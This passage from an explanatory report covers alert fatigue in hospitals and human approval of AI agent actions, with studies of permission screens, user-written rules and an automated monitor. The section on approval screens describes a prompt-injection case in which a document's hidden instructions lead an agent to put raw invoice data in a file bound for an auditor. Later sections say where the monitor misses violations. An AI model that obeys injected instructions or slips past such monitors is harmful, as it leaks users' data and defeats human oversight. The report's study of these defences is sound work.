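Financial incentives can reduce the decline over time. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that the threat of a large loss worked most reliably, particularly for people who had already done the task for ten minutes. Results for newcomers were mixed. In review work, penalizing only misses would also encourage reviewers to flag sound outputs.

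### Removing poor alerts

Hospitals can try to restore attention to alerts by removing useless ones. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, looked for such alerts. Of about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupt clinicians, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides between January and June 2023. Eight of the 11 had steady override rates. Together they appeared about 1.1 million times, and staff took no action in 95% of cases.

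A panel of more than 30 specialists then considered why staff overrode these alerts. The most frequent alert warned doctors that nobody had verified the medicines a patient took at home. It often appeared because the doctor had reached that step before the pharmacist finished it. Another alert, about patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection, surged in April 2023, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Bedside nurses thought infection-control staff should handle it. The team recommended sending it only to those staff, without interrupting them.

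Removing this many alerts is complicated. About half of the interruptions involved regulation or compliance, so the hospital couldn't always switch them off. Staff also acted on about 55,000 of the 1.1 million alerts, and some of those actions may have mattered to patients.

Al Wahsh and colleagues do not report how many alerts remained after any changes or how clinicians responded to them. Their method is good for finding alerts to repair, but it doesn't test whether repairing them reduces fatigue. Comparing acceptance rates before and after would not be enough, because removing alerts that clinicians always override raises the rate even if nobody becomes more attentive. If clinicians accept 10 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, acceptance rises from 10% to 20%. This effect may partly explain the 40% acceptance rate for screened interaction alerts in the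 Harvard-linked practices. A better trial would remove poor alerts from randomly chosen wards, then compare how often clinicians in those wards and the others followed the same valid alerts.

### Approval screens that state the consequence

A permission prompt can leave out the information that would justify refusing an action. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices, but malicious instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful reviewer might well allow the transfer.

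*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen briefly described the action. The second gave its exact details, and the third added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence, stating for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from each group's pooled decisions, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit.

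| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it by consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Reviewers with fuller screens were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. They were also more willing to refuse, which accounts for some of the drop in unsafe approvals. The consequence screen did not help when a violation depended on several steps. Reviewers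 approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they used the log or the consequence screen.

At these median times, a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the consequence screen and 27 with the short description. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so it can't show whether people would still read the longer screen after 200 harmless requests in a row.

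### Rules that users write in advance

Users might avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. In Yan's experiment with a simulated day of errands, 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Prompts fell from 18 per person to about 11. But these people blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who decided on each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter.

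People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most unrequested actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of those. People who reviewed every action individually approved only 40% of the same kinds of request. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, but Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more. The two approval rates also aren't directly comparable, because people who wrote rules were prompted only about actions they had assigned to "ask".

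A firm rule stops an action without relying on anyone's attention later. In the experiment, all the actions that read private information went beyond the assigned tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked every one without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. In other categories, a broad "never" could also block something the user needed, and such rules stopped 11 necessary actions. Narrower rules, such as allowing messages only to people the user has already approved, might avoid some of these mistakes.

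### Leaving people fewer decisions

Software can also make the routine decisions and leave the rest to people. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traced where an agent's files came from and blocked actions that would break the user's restrictions or that it couldn't assess. With the monitor on, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks, compared with 52 without it, and completed 100 of 120 safe tasks, compared with 104. These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor detected fewer violations, and blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of safe tasks completed to 77%.

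Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. For another group in Yan's experiment, an AI model automatically allowed 8 of the 18 actions, all of them necessary for the tasks. The remaining 10 included all 7 unrequested actions, so unrequested actions made up 70% of the prompts instead of 39%. People in this group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% among those who saw all 18 prompts. The difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the improvement one might expect from fewer prompts and more frequent targets. A session of 18 decisions probably gave people little time to tire of prompts, so automatic screening might help more over a working day.

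If the software blocks the obvious faults and people review everything else, screening can also make faults rarer among the items people see. In the earlier example, a checker that stopped 9 of the 10 daily faults would leave 14 reviewers with one fault a day among 9,991 outputs, so each reviewer would see a fault about once in 14 working days.

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people only the cases that the software finds uncertain, but reviewers would still be looking for rare signals if few actions were violations. In their test, the monitor was uncertain about 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions, so most of the uncertain cases were violations. But the test had as many violations as harmless actions. At the same rates, a stream of 10,000 actions a day with 10 violations would produce about 167 uncertain harmless actions a day and one uncertain violation every two days.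 The figure of 167 is rough because it rests on two cases, but uncertain violations would clearly still be rare.

Those signals may also be harder to recognise. The dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed seem to have been harder for its testers to recognise too. An organisation that uses such a classifier should draw many of its probes from the faults the classifier has let through, because Becker's results suggest that reviewers would gain little from practising on the kinds it already blocks.
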